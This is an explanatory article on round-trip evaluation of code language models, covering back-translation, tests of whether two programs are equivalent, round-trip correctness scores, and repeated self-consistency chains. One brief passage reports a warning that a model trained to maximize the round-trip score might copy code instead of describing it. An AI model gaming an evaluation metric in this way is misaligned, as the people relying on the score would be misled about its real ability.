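# Round trips between code and natural-language descriptions: testing language models and making their training data

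## Programs, descriptions and how to tell whether two programs do the same thing

A large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can read code and write a natural-language description of what it does. The description may be a summary, an instruction, or a docstring (the short explanation that Python programmers put at the top of a function). The model can also read a description and write a program to match. Researchers call the first task code summarization and the second code generation. Each task takes as input what the other produces, so a model can do one after the other to make a round trip, either from code to a description and back to code, or from a description to code and back to a description.

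*Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) starts from existing code. The model describes a piece of it (the forward step) and then writes new code from its own description (the backward step). *Beyond Accuracy* (Min, Ding and colleagues, 2023) starts from a description instead. The model writes a program, describes that program, and writes a second program from the new description. Both designs end with two programs to compare. If the trip started from code, one of them is a program that somebody wrote and probably tested. If it started from a description, the model wrote both, and the first may already be wrong.

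Researchers use round trips to test models. If the code that comes back behaves differently from the original, a model made a mistake either in describing the code or in turning the description back into code. This test doesn't require anyone to write a reference description. Researchers also use round trips to make training data, because each trip produces descriptions and programs that another model can learn from. Both uses require knowing whether two programs do the same thing, which is hard to establish.

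### Origins in machine translation

The loop comes from machine translation, where researchers had too few translated sentence pairs and almost unlimited text in single languages. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) translated real German sentences into English by machine and added the resulting pairs to the training data of an English-to-German system, a method they called back-translation. The machine-made English is used only as input, so the system still learns to produce German that people wrote. The extra pairs raised its score by 2.8 to 3.4 points of BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation. Pairing the German sentences with a dummy word instead of the English raised a single system's score by only 0.4 to 0.5 points.

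Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, closed the loop and used it as a training signal. Their method translates a sentence s from language A into a sentence m in language B, and then scores the translation with a reward:

r = α · LM(m) + (1 − α) · log P(s | m)

LM(m) measures how natural m looks as a sentence of language B. P(s | m) is the probability that the return translator assigns to the original sentence, given m. With α set to 0.005, nearly all the weight lay on recovering the original. Starting from a tenth of the available sentence pairs, the French-to-English system reached 27.50 BLEU, against 27.49 for conventional training on all the pairs. Because m is never checked against a correct translation, a mistake that the return translator reliably undoes barely lowers the reward.

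Miceli Barone and Sennrich (2017), in *A parallel corpus of Python functions and documentation strings*, carried back-translation over to code by generating docstrings for Python functions that had none, and gained a modest 0.5 to 0.6 BLEU. Two years later Wei, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Code Generation as a Dual Task of Code Summarization*, trained a summarizer and a generator together. They relied on an identity from probability theory. For a program x and its comment y,

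P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

because both sides equal the probability of finding x and y together. A summarizer supplies P(y | x) and a generator supplies P(x | y). Two models trained separately will usually violate the identity, so Wei and colleagues penalized the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. They added a second penalty to make both models align the same words with the same pieces of code. On a Java dataset the BLEU score of the generated comments rose from 41.01 to 42.39. No text makes a round trip in this method, since each model trains on human-written pairs and only the penalties connect them. It did, however, establish description and generation as two halves of one problem.

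### A worked example

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a collection of 974 short Python tasks, each with a brief description, a solution and three tests. Task 472 asks for a function that checks whether a list of numbers forms a full run of consecutive integers without repeats. In *EVALOOOP*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave this task to o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, in an experiment that has a model repeat the loop many times.

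On its first attempt o3-mini wrote a correct program, called the strict program here. It returns False for an empty list. For any other list it returns True only if two conditions hold:

- `max(lst) - min(lst) + 1 == len(lst)`, so the list has as many entries as there are integers from its smallest to its largest value;
- `set(lst) == set(range(min(lst), max(lst) + 1))`, so every integer in that span occurs in the list. (A Python set discards repeats.)

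In the fifth loop, o3-mini wrote a shorter program that keeps the empty-list check and the set condition but drops the length condition. This is the lenient program. The two programs give the following outputs on five inputs.

| Input | Strict program | Lenient program | Same output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] | True | True | yes |
| [] | False | False | yes |
| [1, 2, 4] | False | False | yes |
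| [7] | True | True | yes |
| [1, 2, 2, 3] | False | True | no |

These programs are small enough that a short argument shows exactly which inputs they disagree on. They can differ only when the set condition holds and the length condition fails. When the set condition holds, the list has max − min + 1 distinct values, so the length condition fails exactly when the list contains a repeat. The programs therefore disagree on lists of integers that have a repeat and no gap, and agree on all others.

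In the fifth loop, o3-mini worked from a description that asks whether the list contains "an unbroken sequence of consecutive integers from its minimum to its maximum value". Fang and colleagues treat this as equivalent to the original task and locate the fault in the new code, which is debatable because the description no longer forbids repeats. The list [1, 2, 2, 3] does contain every integer from 1 to 3, so the new code, which accepts it, is a fair implementation of the description. The ban on repeats had probably dropped out of a description before it dropped out of the code. Comparing the two programs shows that a round trip has changed something, but it doesn't show which step made the change.

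### Why no general method exists

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output on every possible input. No procedure can decide this for all pairs of programs. For any program P, we can write one program that runs P, discards the result and returns 0, and another that returns 0 immediately. These two programs are equivalent exactly when P eventually finishes, so a procedure that decided equivalence would also decide whether any program finishes. That question is known as the halting problem, and its undecidability goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936.

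The result rules out a universal method, but it still allows proofs about particular programs, like the one just given for task 472. An evaluation may involve thousands of programs, though, and nobody can supply a separate proof for each pair. Researchers therefore use approximations, such as comparing the programs' text, running them, or asking a model.

### Comparing the text

Exact match counts two programs as the same only if their text is identical. It almost never accepts two programs that behave differently, since identical code behaves identically under the same conditions. But it can reject programs that do the same thing, because renaming one variable is enough to make the text differ.

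BLEU gives a candidate text partial credit for overlapping with a reference text. It calculates the share of the candidate's single words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, that also occur in the reference, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and multiplies it by a penalty for candidates that are too short. Partial credit is acceptable for translation because good translations of a sentence tend to share words. In code, however, a small difference in the text can change what the program does. The lenient program, for example, repeats the strict program's set comparison almost symbol for symbol but omits one short condition.

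Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested how well BLEU scores indicate correctness on HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They used BLEU to compare a model's correct and incorrect solutions with the reference solutions. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

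CodeBLEU tries to repair this by looking at the structure of code as well as its words. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on training code-writing models, writes it out as a weighted sum:

CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU_w + γ · Match_ast + δ · Match_df, with α + β + γ + δ = 1

BLEU_w is a version of BLEU that gives more weight to the programming language's keywords. Match_ast compares the programs' syntax trees, which record how expressions and statements nest, and Match_df compares how values flow between variables. The same paper uses the score only to monitor whether training is stable, not to choose between models.

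Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, tested CodeBLEU and three other measures that score code without running it, and found that all four track how alike two programs look. Their first example is a function that checks whether a word is a palindrome. Changing one "not equal" sign to "equal" leaves the text 99% similar but breaks the function, and they give the two versions a functional similarity of 0.00. A rewrite that compares the word with its reverse behaves identically to the original but has a surface similarity of only 0.48. The 0.00 cannot hold for every string, because both versions return False on "abc", the broken one because the middle letter equals itself. Functional similarity scores like this one depend on which inputs are used. Dristi and Dwyer also counted 93 papers between 2021 and 2025 that used CodeBLEU in their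 evaluations.

### Running the programs

A unit test runs a program on a given input and compares the result with the expected one. In MBPP, a test is a single line of Python. The test given to o3-mini for task 472 checks that the function returns True for [1, 2, 3, 4, 5].

Unit tests underlie the usual score for code generation, pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves on its first attempt. Chen and colleagues estimate the more general pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, by drawing n programs per task and counting the c that pass every test:

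pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k programs picked from the n all fail. For k = 1 the expression reduces to c / n, so a task where 50 of 200 programs pass contributes 0.25.

Passing a set of tests shows only that a program gives the right answers on the inputs tested. HumanEval+, from *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), adds automatically generated tests to HumanEval, about 764 per problem according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). The extra tests exposed a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the original ones.

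The same weakness affects comparisons between two programs. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026), Dristi and Dwyer asked six models to simplify or speed up existing programs without changing what they do. They ran each old and new version on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and found 933 rewrites that changed the behaviour. Of these, 202 (about 22%) passed every test that came with the benchmark. APPS, a collection of competition problems, has 21.2 tests per problem compared with 3.0 for MBPP, but a slightly larger share of the changed programs passed the APPS tests. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the APPS tests exercise the same paths through the code.

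In a round trip, the first program may itself be wrong, so checking the second against the expected answers does not show whether it preserves the first program's behaviour, errors included. Min and colleagues consider two ways to use existing tests to check this. One is the pass/fail match, which counts two programs as matching if both pass the tests or both fail them. Two programs that pass every test are only known to agree on the inputs tested, although Min and colleagues write that they must be identical in meaning. For example, the strict and lenient programs both pass the single test from task 472, so they count as a perfect match.

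A match is even harder to interpret when both programs fail. For task 472, a program that always returns True and one that always returns False each get some of the five inputs in the table wrong. Both fail, so they agree under the pass/fail match even though they never give the same output.

For this reason Min and colleagues propose the Test Output Match (TOM), which ignores the expected answers and compares the outputs directly:

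TOM = number of test inputs on which the two outputs match / total number of test inputs

The always-True and always-False programs get a TOM of 0. The strict and lenient programs give the same output on four of the five inputs in the table, so their TOM is 4 / 5 = 0.8. When a program crashes, TOM compares the full error message, so two programs that fail for different reasons do not count as agreeing. In the paper's experiments, TOM followed human judgements of sameness more closely than the pass/fail match did.

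TOM measures only agreement, so two programs that share a bug can still score 1. It also depends on which inputs are tested. With only the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], the TOM of the strict and lenient programs is 1 / 1 = 1. If [2, 2] replaces [7] in the table, the TOM over the table's inputs falls to 0.6.

Differential fuzzing addresses the shortage of test inputs. A fuzzer generates many inputs, typically by altering earlier ones and keeping those that reach new parts of the code. In differential fuzzing, the fuzzer runs both programs on every input and compares what they return. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) automates this process and defines similarity much as TOM does, as the share of inputs on which the programs have the same outcome. It counts two crashes as the same outcome, even if the error messages differ.

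Testing on many inputs can still miss a difference between two programs, as task 472 shows. If a generator draws random lists of four whole numbers between 1 and 100, only 5,014 of the 100 million possible lists have a repeat and no gap, the combination that separates the strict and lenient programs. A run of 1,000 random lists would include no such list about 95% of the time, and the programs would appear identical. If the generator draws numbers from 1 to 5 instead, 169 of the 625 possible lists separate the programs, and the expected similarity drops to about 0.73. Checking that the tests run every line of code would not reveal the problem either, because [] and [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] together execute every line of both programs.

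DIFUZZI therefore has a language model write an input generator for each reference program. For a program that searches a sorted list, the generator makes sorted lists and picks a target that is only sometimes in the list. The tool checks that the generator runs and that the reference program accepts its inputs, and sends any errors back to the model to fix. By default it then tries 1,000 distinct inputs, or as many as it can in 60 seconds.

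Dristi and Dwyer compared DIFUZZI with other methods on 500 pairs of programs. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their best estimate of the true similarity (1 would mean an identical ordering). CodeScore, a model trained to predict test results without running anything, reached 0.35 on the Python pairs, and the best language model reached 0.86. The comparison favours fuzzing somewhat, because the estimate of true similarity is the share of matching outputs on the benchmarks' own tests. DIFUZZI still failed to detect a difference in 8% of the differing pairs in which the second program was an independent solution rather than a small edit of the first. Dristi and Dwyer state that agreement on the inputs tried does not prove equivalence.

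Comparing outputs misses some differences between programs. One sorting function may take a thousand times as long as another and return the same list. DIFUZZI compares only returned values and printed text, so it counts a program that also deletes a file as the same as one that doesn't. Comparing outputs also requires running the code, and much of what programmers write can't run without other files, databases or network services.

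### Asking a model to judge

A language model can read two programs and estimate how similarly they behave. This needs no tests and works even on fragments that cannot run, but it provides no evidence for the estimate.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *SONAR*, measure how much that matters for descriptions of code. They used 84 pairs of model-written summaries for which two of the researchers had agreed on the more correct one. A method that regenerated code from each summary and fuzzed it against the original scored the same summary higher in 96% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the code and summaries directly, did so in 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 51%. Picking at random would give 50%, but ties count against a scorer here, so the two models may have tied the summaries more often than they chose the wrong one. The size of the gap should be treated with some caution because the researchers who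 judged the pairs also built the regeneration method.

Judges do better when the difference between two programs is small and local. In the *DIFUZZI* experiments, the three judge models detected 95% to 100% of the behaviour changes caused by a single edit. When the second program was an independent solution to the same problem, detection rates fell to 82% for Kimi K2.5, 75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 51% for Qwen 2.5 Coder. Dristi and Dwyer also asked each judge for inputs on which the programs would differ. For the independent solutions, the programs did differ when run on 86% of Kimi's suggested inputs, but on only 11% of Qwen's.

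Running the inputs a judge suggests is an easy safeguard, but it can only check a verdict that two programs differ, because a verdict of equivalence comes with no input to run. If a judge suggests [1, 2, 2, 3] for task 472, for example, anyone with a Python interpreter can run both programs on that list and confirm that they differ.

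## Round-trip correctness: scoring a model without human-written descriptions

Allamanis and colleagues designed their round trip to test models on kinds of software that hand-made benchmarks leave out. HumanEval and MBPP consist of short, self-contained exercises, and ARCADE, a set of data-science problems in notebooks, covers a few popular Python libraries. Extending such benchmarks to web frameworks or file parsers means paying skilled programmers to write tasks, solutions and tests. Open-source projects already contain the solutions and often the tests, so Allamanis and colleagues have the model under test write the missing descriptions.

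Round-trip correctness (RTC) borrows its idea from property-based testing, in which a programmer states a property that must hold for every input instead of listing inputs with their expected outputs. For example, zipping a file and then unzipping it must return the original. A testing tool can check this on any number of files without being given the expected zipped versions. RTC applies the same reasoning to describing code and writing it.

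### The formula and forward lift

Let M be the model that describes code and M⁻¹ the model that writes code from a description. They are normally one language model with two different prompts. For a piece of code x,

RTC(x) = E over y ~ M(x) [ E over x̂ ~ M⁻¹(y) [ sim(x̂, x) ] ]

Here y is a description sampled from the model given x, x̂ is a program sampled from the model given y, and E is the expected value. The function sim measures how similar x̂ is to x, using any of the comparisons from exact match to unit tests. RTC can be no more reliable than the comparison chosen.

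Nobody can average over every description a model might write, so the researchers draw a few samples. With N_f descriptions and N_b programs per description, the estimate is

RTC(x) ≈ (1 / (N_f · N_b)) · Σ over y Σ over x̂ sim(x̂, x)

Most of their experiments use three descriptions and one program for each description. They sample the descriptions at a temperature of 0.8 and the programs at 0.1. A higher temperature makes a model's output more random, so the descriptions tend to differ, while each program stays close to the model's most probable answer. Time and computing limits kept them from trying other settings.

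A model can sometimes rebuild missing code without any description, because the surrounding code makes it obvious. Forward lift corrects for this by subtracting the score that the model gets with an uninformative text ε, such as "TODO: Implement.":

L(x) = RTC(x) − E over x̂ ~ M⁻¹(ε) [ sim(x̂, x) ]

A positive lift means the description helped, while a negative lift suggests it confused the model. A lift near zero is ambiguous, since the description may be uninformative or the code may be easy to guess without one. If a model rebuilds a region 90% of the time without a description, even a perfect description can't raise the score by more than 10 percentage points.

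Lift is also only a rough measure of how well a model describes code. The same model writes the description and then writes code from it, so a high lift may come from clear writing or from skill at following instructions. Ashok, Thomason and May (2026), in *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs*, separate these skills by giving every model's descriptions to one fixed code-writing model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. Differences in the scores then come from the descriptions. They also rename every function `test_func` and its inputs `arg0`, `arg1` and so on, which removes the hints that lift has to subtract. However, their benchmark tests a different skill, because the models can't read the code and have to work out what it does by trying inputs.

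### The procedure

The version for writing code, SynthesisRTC, has five steps.

1. Select one or more consecutive statements, 32 to 384 characters long, that the project's tests execute. Delete them and rerun the tests. If the results don't change, discard the region.
2. Show the model the region within its surrounding code and ask for a concise description of at most 128 characters.
3. Replace the region with a TODO comment, the kind of note that programmers leave to mark unfinished work, containing the description.
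4. Ask the model to write the code that the comment calls for.
5. Run the project's tests. The similarity is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

The deletion check in the first step removes about 40% of the sampled regions. It guarantees that the tests fail when the code is missing, but they may still pass when the code is slightly wrong, as the single MBPP test for task 472 did with the lenient program. These false passes raise RTC.

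The limit in the second step keeps the model from copying out a long region. Allamanis and colleagues consider such copying unlikely in ordinary models, but warn that it could appear in a model trained to maximize RTC.

### Three descriptions of one region

A function in more-itertools, a Python library, goes through a sequence and returns each item that hasn't appeared among the last n items. It keeps those items in a queue called `window` and records in `counts` how often each one occurs there. The selected region runs once the window is full. It lowers the oldest item's count by one, or deletes the entry if the count was 1. It doesn't remove the item from the window, because the queue has a maximum length and automatically drops its oldest item when a new one is added.

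Gemini Pro, a Google model, described this region three times and wrote one piece of code from each description.

The first description covers the change to the counts but omits the condition that the window must be full. The new code therefore tries to remove an item from the window on every pass. The window is empty on the first pass, so the program crashes.

The second description includes the condition. It also includes the instruction to "discard the oldest element", which is ambiguous because the original code only reads that element. Gemini Pro's code follows the phrase literally and removes the element from the window. This happens to be harmless because the queue was about to drop the same element, and the tests pass.

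The third description is wrong. It describes setting a variable to the item at a position that works out to be the newest in the window, and it leaves out the counts. The resulting line of code fails on the first pass because it divides by the length of the window, which is then zero.

One of the three attempts passes, so the region's score is (0 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1/3. All three pieces of code reasonably implement their descriptions, so both failures come from the descriptions. Allamanis and colleagues picked this example by hand to illustrate common errors. They often saw descriptions leave out an important part of the logic. Other descriptions, especially of short regions, list the code's operations without stating its purpose.

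### Results on HumanEval and ARCADE

To test whether RTC measures coding ability, Allamanis and colleagues compared it with pass@1 on problems that have both human-written descriptions and tests. On HumanEval, they removed each function's docstring and had the model describe the body of the reference solution. The model then rewrote the body from the function's first line and that description. The table gives the results for five Google models in percent. Its last column is the score with an uninformative description, which equals RTC minus lift.

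| Model | pass@1 | RTC | Forward lift | Score without a description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5 | 8.3 | −0.2 | 8.5 |
| PaLM 2-S+ | 29.3 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4 | 18.9 | 3.7 | 15.2 |
| PaLM 2-S* | 37.6 | 18.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 67.7 | 28.5 | 12.0 | 16.5 |

Gemini Nano 2 and PaLM 2-S* have almost the same RTC, but Nano 2 gets most of its score by completing functions from their first lines alone, while more than half of PaLM 2-S*'s score depends on its descriptions. PaLM 2-S's descriptions did not raise its score.

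The correlation between RTC and pass@1 across these models is 0.95. It is also 0.95 on ARCADE, where RTC runs from 2.7% to 11.1% and pass@1 from 5.5% to 18.3%. The revised paper extends the comparison to seven models, with DeepSeekCoder-33B at the upper end, and the rank correlation is then 0.96 on HumanEval and 0.93 on ARCADE. (The paper prints 0.90 and 0.81 as rank correlations of the usual kind, Spearman's, but those are the values of a stricter statistic, Kendall's tau.)

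RTC is far below pass@1 for every model, between 36% and 57% of it on HumanEval, mainly because the model has to describe the code first. It then writes new code from its own short description, which may omit a condition, rather than from a docstring that a person wrote to define the task. RTC also averages over all three descriptions, including the bad ones.

If a model wrote code from its own adequate descriptions as reliably as from human docstrings, and always failed with inadequate ones, RTC divided by pass@1 would be the share of its descriptions that are adequate. For Gemini Pro, that share would be about 42%. The true share could well be lower, because Gemini Pro solved 16.5% of the problems with no description.

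A model can also write an unfaithful program from a good description. When Ashok and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-30B the reference descriptions for their 741 test functions, its programs matched the originals on an average of 73% of test inputs. GPT-4o reached 72%. The functions come from the benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and CruxEval, so even on short, familiar problems, some of the errors in a round trip arise when the model turns the description back into code.

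### How much the correlation supports

Results from seven models are weak support for Allamanis and colleagues' conclusion that RTC is a valid measure of real-world performance. Under the usual assumptions, a correlation of 0.96 from seven points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.99. The models' pass@1 on HumanEval also ranges from 19.5% to at least 67.7%, and almost any sensible coding test would rank models that far apart in about the same order.

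Telling similar models apart is harder. PaLM 2-S* beats Gemini Nano 2 by 4.2 points on pass@1, but Nano 2 leads by 0.6 points on RTC. With only 164 problems, chance could explain either gap.

Model size might also explain the correlation, since larger models tend to do better at most tasks. Allamanis and colleagues respond that the three PaLM 2 models have the same number of parameters and still rank in the same order on both measures. This is a fair argument, but three models are a small sample.

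The larger difficulty is that RTC is meant for code without human-written descriptions, where there is no pass@1 to check it against. The correlation between RTC and pass@1 comes from short exercises and notebook problems, and from models released in 2023 and early 2024. Anyone who uses RTC on a large software project assumes that the correlation holds there too. Min and colleagues also dispute the interpretation, arguing that consistency is a different quality from accuracy.

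### Fifty-eight open-source projects

For the wider test, Allamanis and colleagues started with 77 permissively licensed Python projects whose tests all passed. They drew 100 regions from each and dropped any project that yielded fewer than 80, which left 5,961 regions from 58 projects. These figures don't quite match, since 58 projects would give at most 5,800 regions. A caption in the first version of the paper gives the number of projects as 60. Both steps of the round trip included at most 1,024 characters of surrounding code, so that models able to read long files had no advantage.

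RTC varied widely between projects for both models tested, Gemini Pro and the smaller Gemini Nano 2. Both did very well on TheAlgorithms, a collection of textbook algorithms written for teaching. Scores were lowest on jedi, a library that analyses Python code for autocompletion. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.75 across projects, so they mostly scored low on the same ones.

Allamanis and colleagues take the spread as evidence that HumanEval and ARCADE miss much of what programmers work on. This is plausible, but part of the spread may come from the projects' tests. Thorough tests reject flawed code that weaker tests let through, so a project with thorough tests will appear harder. Copies of textbook algorithms are also common online, so the models were probably trained on many versions of the code in TheAlgorithms.

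Average lift was 7.0% for Gemini Nano 2 and 21.5% for Gemini Pro, nearly double their lifts on HumanEval. The likely reason is that HumanEval's function names reveal much of what the code should do. A model can complete `is_palindrome(string: str) -> bool` with little help from a description, but it has fewer clues when it has to fill in a few statements in the middle of a large file. Descriptions therefore matter more in real projects, and lift is more informative there.

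### Scoring edits

The second version of the method, EditingRTC, applies the round trip to changes in code. The model receives a snippet before and after an edit and describes the change. It then has to make the edit using only the old snippet and its own description. Allamanis and colleagues used 1,000 examples from CodeReviewer, a collection of GitHub review comments paired with the code changes that followed them, in nine programming languages.

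These snippets had no tests, and an edit counted as correct only if it matched the original edit exactly. Gemini Nano 2 scored 5.2% and Gemini Pro 12.9%. The lifts were 4.8% and 12.4%, so without a description the models almost never guessed the edit. Their BLEU scores were close, at 72.3 and 73.7, because an edit leaves most of a snippet unchanged and a model that changes nothing already scores well.

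Exact match has the opposite fault. It can fail an edit over a harmless difference, and this is more likely the longer the edit is. Gemini Nano 2's outputs averaged 303 characters when they scored above zero and 454 when they scored zero. Low scores on long edits may therefore be due as much to the strict comparison as to the model's ability.

Comparing a model's description with the human review comment, the usual alternative, works badly on this dataset. In one example the edit replaces the address `localhost` with `127.0.0.1`, but the reviewer asks the programmer to check whether another program has finished. Gemini Pro's three descriptions all mention the address, and all three led to exactly the right edit. Their average BLEU score against the comment was 1.8 out of 100. Across the whole sample, the models' descriptions scored 0.5 and 1.0. Here the round trip is clearly the better test.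 Even so, one of the three descriptions is little more than an instruction to replace one string with the other, and describing an edit this small is nearly the same as copying it.

### Tests on newer models

*RTL-BenchLS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication with newer models. It runs round trips on Verilog, a language for specifying digital circuits. Equivalence is decidable for circuits, unlike for programs in general, because a circuit has a finite number of possible states, and commercial tools can prove that two designs are equivalent. A pass in this experiment is therefore much stronger evidence than a pass on a project's unit tests.

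Wang and colleagues also tested the models in the ordinary way, on two existing benchmarks where a model writes a design from a human-written specification. The table gives the percentage of designs each model got right.

| Model | VerilogEval, ordinary | VerilogEval, round trip | RTLLM, ordinary | RTLLM, round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.1 | 62.2 | 68.0 | 36.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5 | 50.0 | 74.0 | 44.0 |
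| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 62.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 45.5 | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 58.3 | 30.1 | 56.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 53.2 | 12.2 | 50.0 | 12.0 |

Round-trip scores are again lower for every model. The correlation between the two kinds of score is 0.91 on VerilogEval, close to the 2024 result, but only 0.64 on RTLLM, where GPT-4o comes fourth on the ordinary test and first on the round trip. RTLLM has 50 designs, so each is worth two points, and six models are too few for a firm conclusion. Still, the results suggest that round-trip and ordinary test scores do correlate, but less strongly than 0.96.

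On 420 designs from the paper's own, harder collection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score for a round trip through plain prose, at 23.1%. It scored 39.5% when the prompt encouraged tables and diagram-style descriptions, and 52.1% when it translated the design into Python instead of describing it. With plain prose, the six models ranked in the same order as in the VerilogEval round trip. This supports the practical case for the method, which can use as much existing code as people collect and still distinguishes between models when older benchmarks have become too easy.

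Wang and colleagues also show that scores depend strongly on the length allowed for descriptions. When they raised the limit from half the length of the code to its full length, all eight models they tested improved, and DeepSeek-v3.2 went from 10.3% to 19.5%. Scores obtained under different limits therefore aren't comparable. Shorter descriptions lose details that a circuit needs. For a design that computes a checksum, GPT-4o wrote that "certain bits" are combined without giving their positions, and its reconstruction failed. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 listed positions 0, 5 and 12 and succeeded. The 128-character limit in the 2024 paper is a third of the length of its longest regions, so its scores partly measure how well a model compresses.

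Evidence from outside code is weaker. In *ConsistencyChecker*, Hong, Yu and You (2025) had models translate paragraphs into other languages and back three times, and measured how much of the meaning survived. The models' scores correlated above 0.7 with an automatic ranking from WMT 2024, a translation competition. They also tested models on programming, but the correlation covers only translation.

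Other methods also avoid human-written answers. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) samples several programs from the same task description and measures how often they disagree. If two programs give different outputs for an input that has only one right output, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement provides a provable lower bound on the model's error rate, which RTC does not. On two benchmarks and 16 models, this measure alone detected two-thirds of the incorrect programs without false alarms, and its ranking of the models agreed strongly with a test-based one. However, it needs a description of each task, which RTC was designed to do without. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) uses no descriptions and requires a model to recover the exact original by reasoning through a program's execution.

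*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) extends the editing version to 52 kinds of document, from accounts to sheet music. The model makes an edit, then undoes it in a separate session, and a scoring function written for that kind of document measures how much of the original remains. After one round trip, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 96.8% across all the documents and GPT-4o averaged 45.6%. Python files were the easiest, and 17 of the 19 models kept them essentially intact after ten round trips.

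A model's score after one trip did not always predict its score after later trips. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after the first trip, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but after ten trips GPT-5 had fallen to 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1%.

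## Repeated round trips and the difference between consistency and correctness

Min and colleagues designed IdentityChain to test what happens when a model keeps describing and rewriting its own output, which a single round trip can't show. The method repeats the trip up to five times. At each step it compares the new program with the previous one instead of with a correct solution, so a model can do well on the test even if its programs don't do the task correctly.

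### Two definitions

The chain starts from a human-written description d₀. The model writes a program p₀ from d₀, describes p₀ in a new description d₁, writes p₁ from d₁, and so on. Let sem(·) be the meaning of a description or program. For a program, this is the output it gives for each input. The model is self-consistent on d₀ if, for every i from 0 upwards,

sem(pᵢ) = sem(dᵢ₊₁) = sem(pᵢ₊₁)

This condition does not include the original description d₀, so a model can meet it even if the first program, p₀, is wrong. The model is strongly self-consistent if sem(d₀) = sem(p₀) also holds, which requires p₀ to be correct.

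Suppose a task asks for the largest number in a list. A model writes a program that sets a variable to 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. The program correctly returns 8 for [3, 8, 5], but it returns 0 for [−4, −1] instead of −1. If the model accurately describes the program as returning the largest number, or 0 when no number is positive, a program that follows this description will have the same fault. The model can repeat this round trip indefinitely, so it is self-consistent on the task, but it is not strongly self-consistent because its first program is wrong.

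Now suppose the model describes the faulty program simply as returning the largest number in the list. This description misstates what the program does but matches the task, so the next program will probably return −1. IdentityChain counts this accidental repair as a failure.

In a footnote, Min and colleagues imagine a model that writes the same program whatever description it is given. If the model also described that program correctly, it would be self-consistent on every task even though it would be useful for almost none of them. They therefore recommend looking at strong self-consistency first and using the other scores to find a model's weaknesses.

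### How the chain runs

Because a chain can't run forever and meanings can't be compared directly, Min and colleagues stop after five steps and compare each program's test outputs with those of the program before it, a measure called Test Output Match. SCₙ is the share of problems on which the outputs match on every test through all n steps. SSCₙ is the share on which the first program is also correct. A problem that fails at one step counts as failed at every later step, so neither score can rise as the chain gets longer.

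The method doesn't check the descriptions directly, but assumes that a wrong description will almost always lead to a program that behaves differently. To test this, Min and colleagues had people judge whether GPT-3.5's descriptions matched its programs. These judgements correlated only moderately (0.46) with the Test Output Match. Part of the disagreement may arise because the judges rejected any description that contained a wrong input-output example, even if the rest was correct, and a wrong example need not affect the next program.

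Function names could also distort the results, because a model that started with a wrong program could then write a correct one by following the name instead of the description. IdentityChain therefore renames every function `func` after the first step.

The models use greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next piece of text, so the same input always produces the same output. If a program or description is identical to the one before it, every later step will repeat, and the chain can stop early. Most failures occurred within the first three steps, after which the scores levelled off or fell only slightly. At higher temperatures, all models became less self-consistent, but their ranking mostly stayed the same.

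### Results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

The main experiment used 163 HumanEval problems with an average of 16.5 tests each, taken from a reduced version of HumanEval+. The table gives the results in percent for six of the thirteen models in the final version of the paper, all from 2023 or early 2024.

| Model | pass@1 | SC₁ | SC₅ | SSC₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 81.0 | 81.0 | 68.1 | 59.5 |
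| GPT-4 | 74.8 | 84.0 | 76.1 | 63.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.8 | 56.4 | 50.3 | 40.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 54.6 | 44.2 | 27.6 | 20.2 |
| StarChat-Beta (15B) | 25.2 | 19.6 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| Code Llama-Instruct (7B) | 16.0 | 17.8 | 14.1 | 4.3 |

GPT-4 solved 122 problems on its first attempt and GPT-3.5 solved 117, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But GPT-4 was self-consistent through five steps on 124 problems, compared with 82 for GPT-3.5, which is too large a difference for chance to explain.

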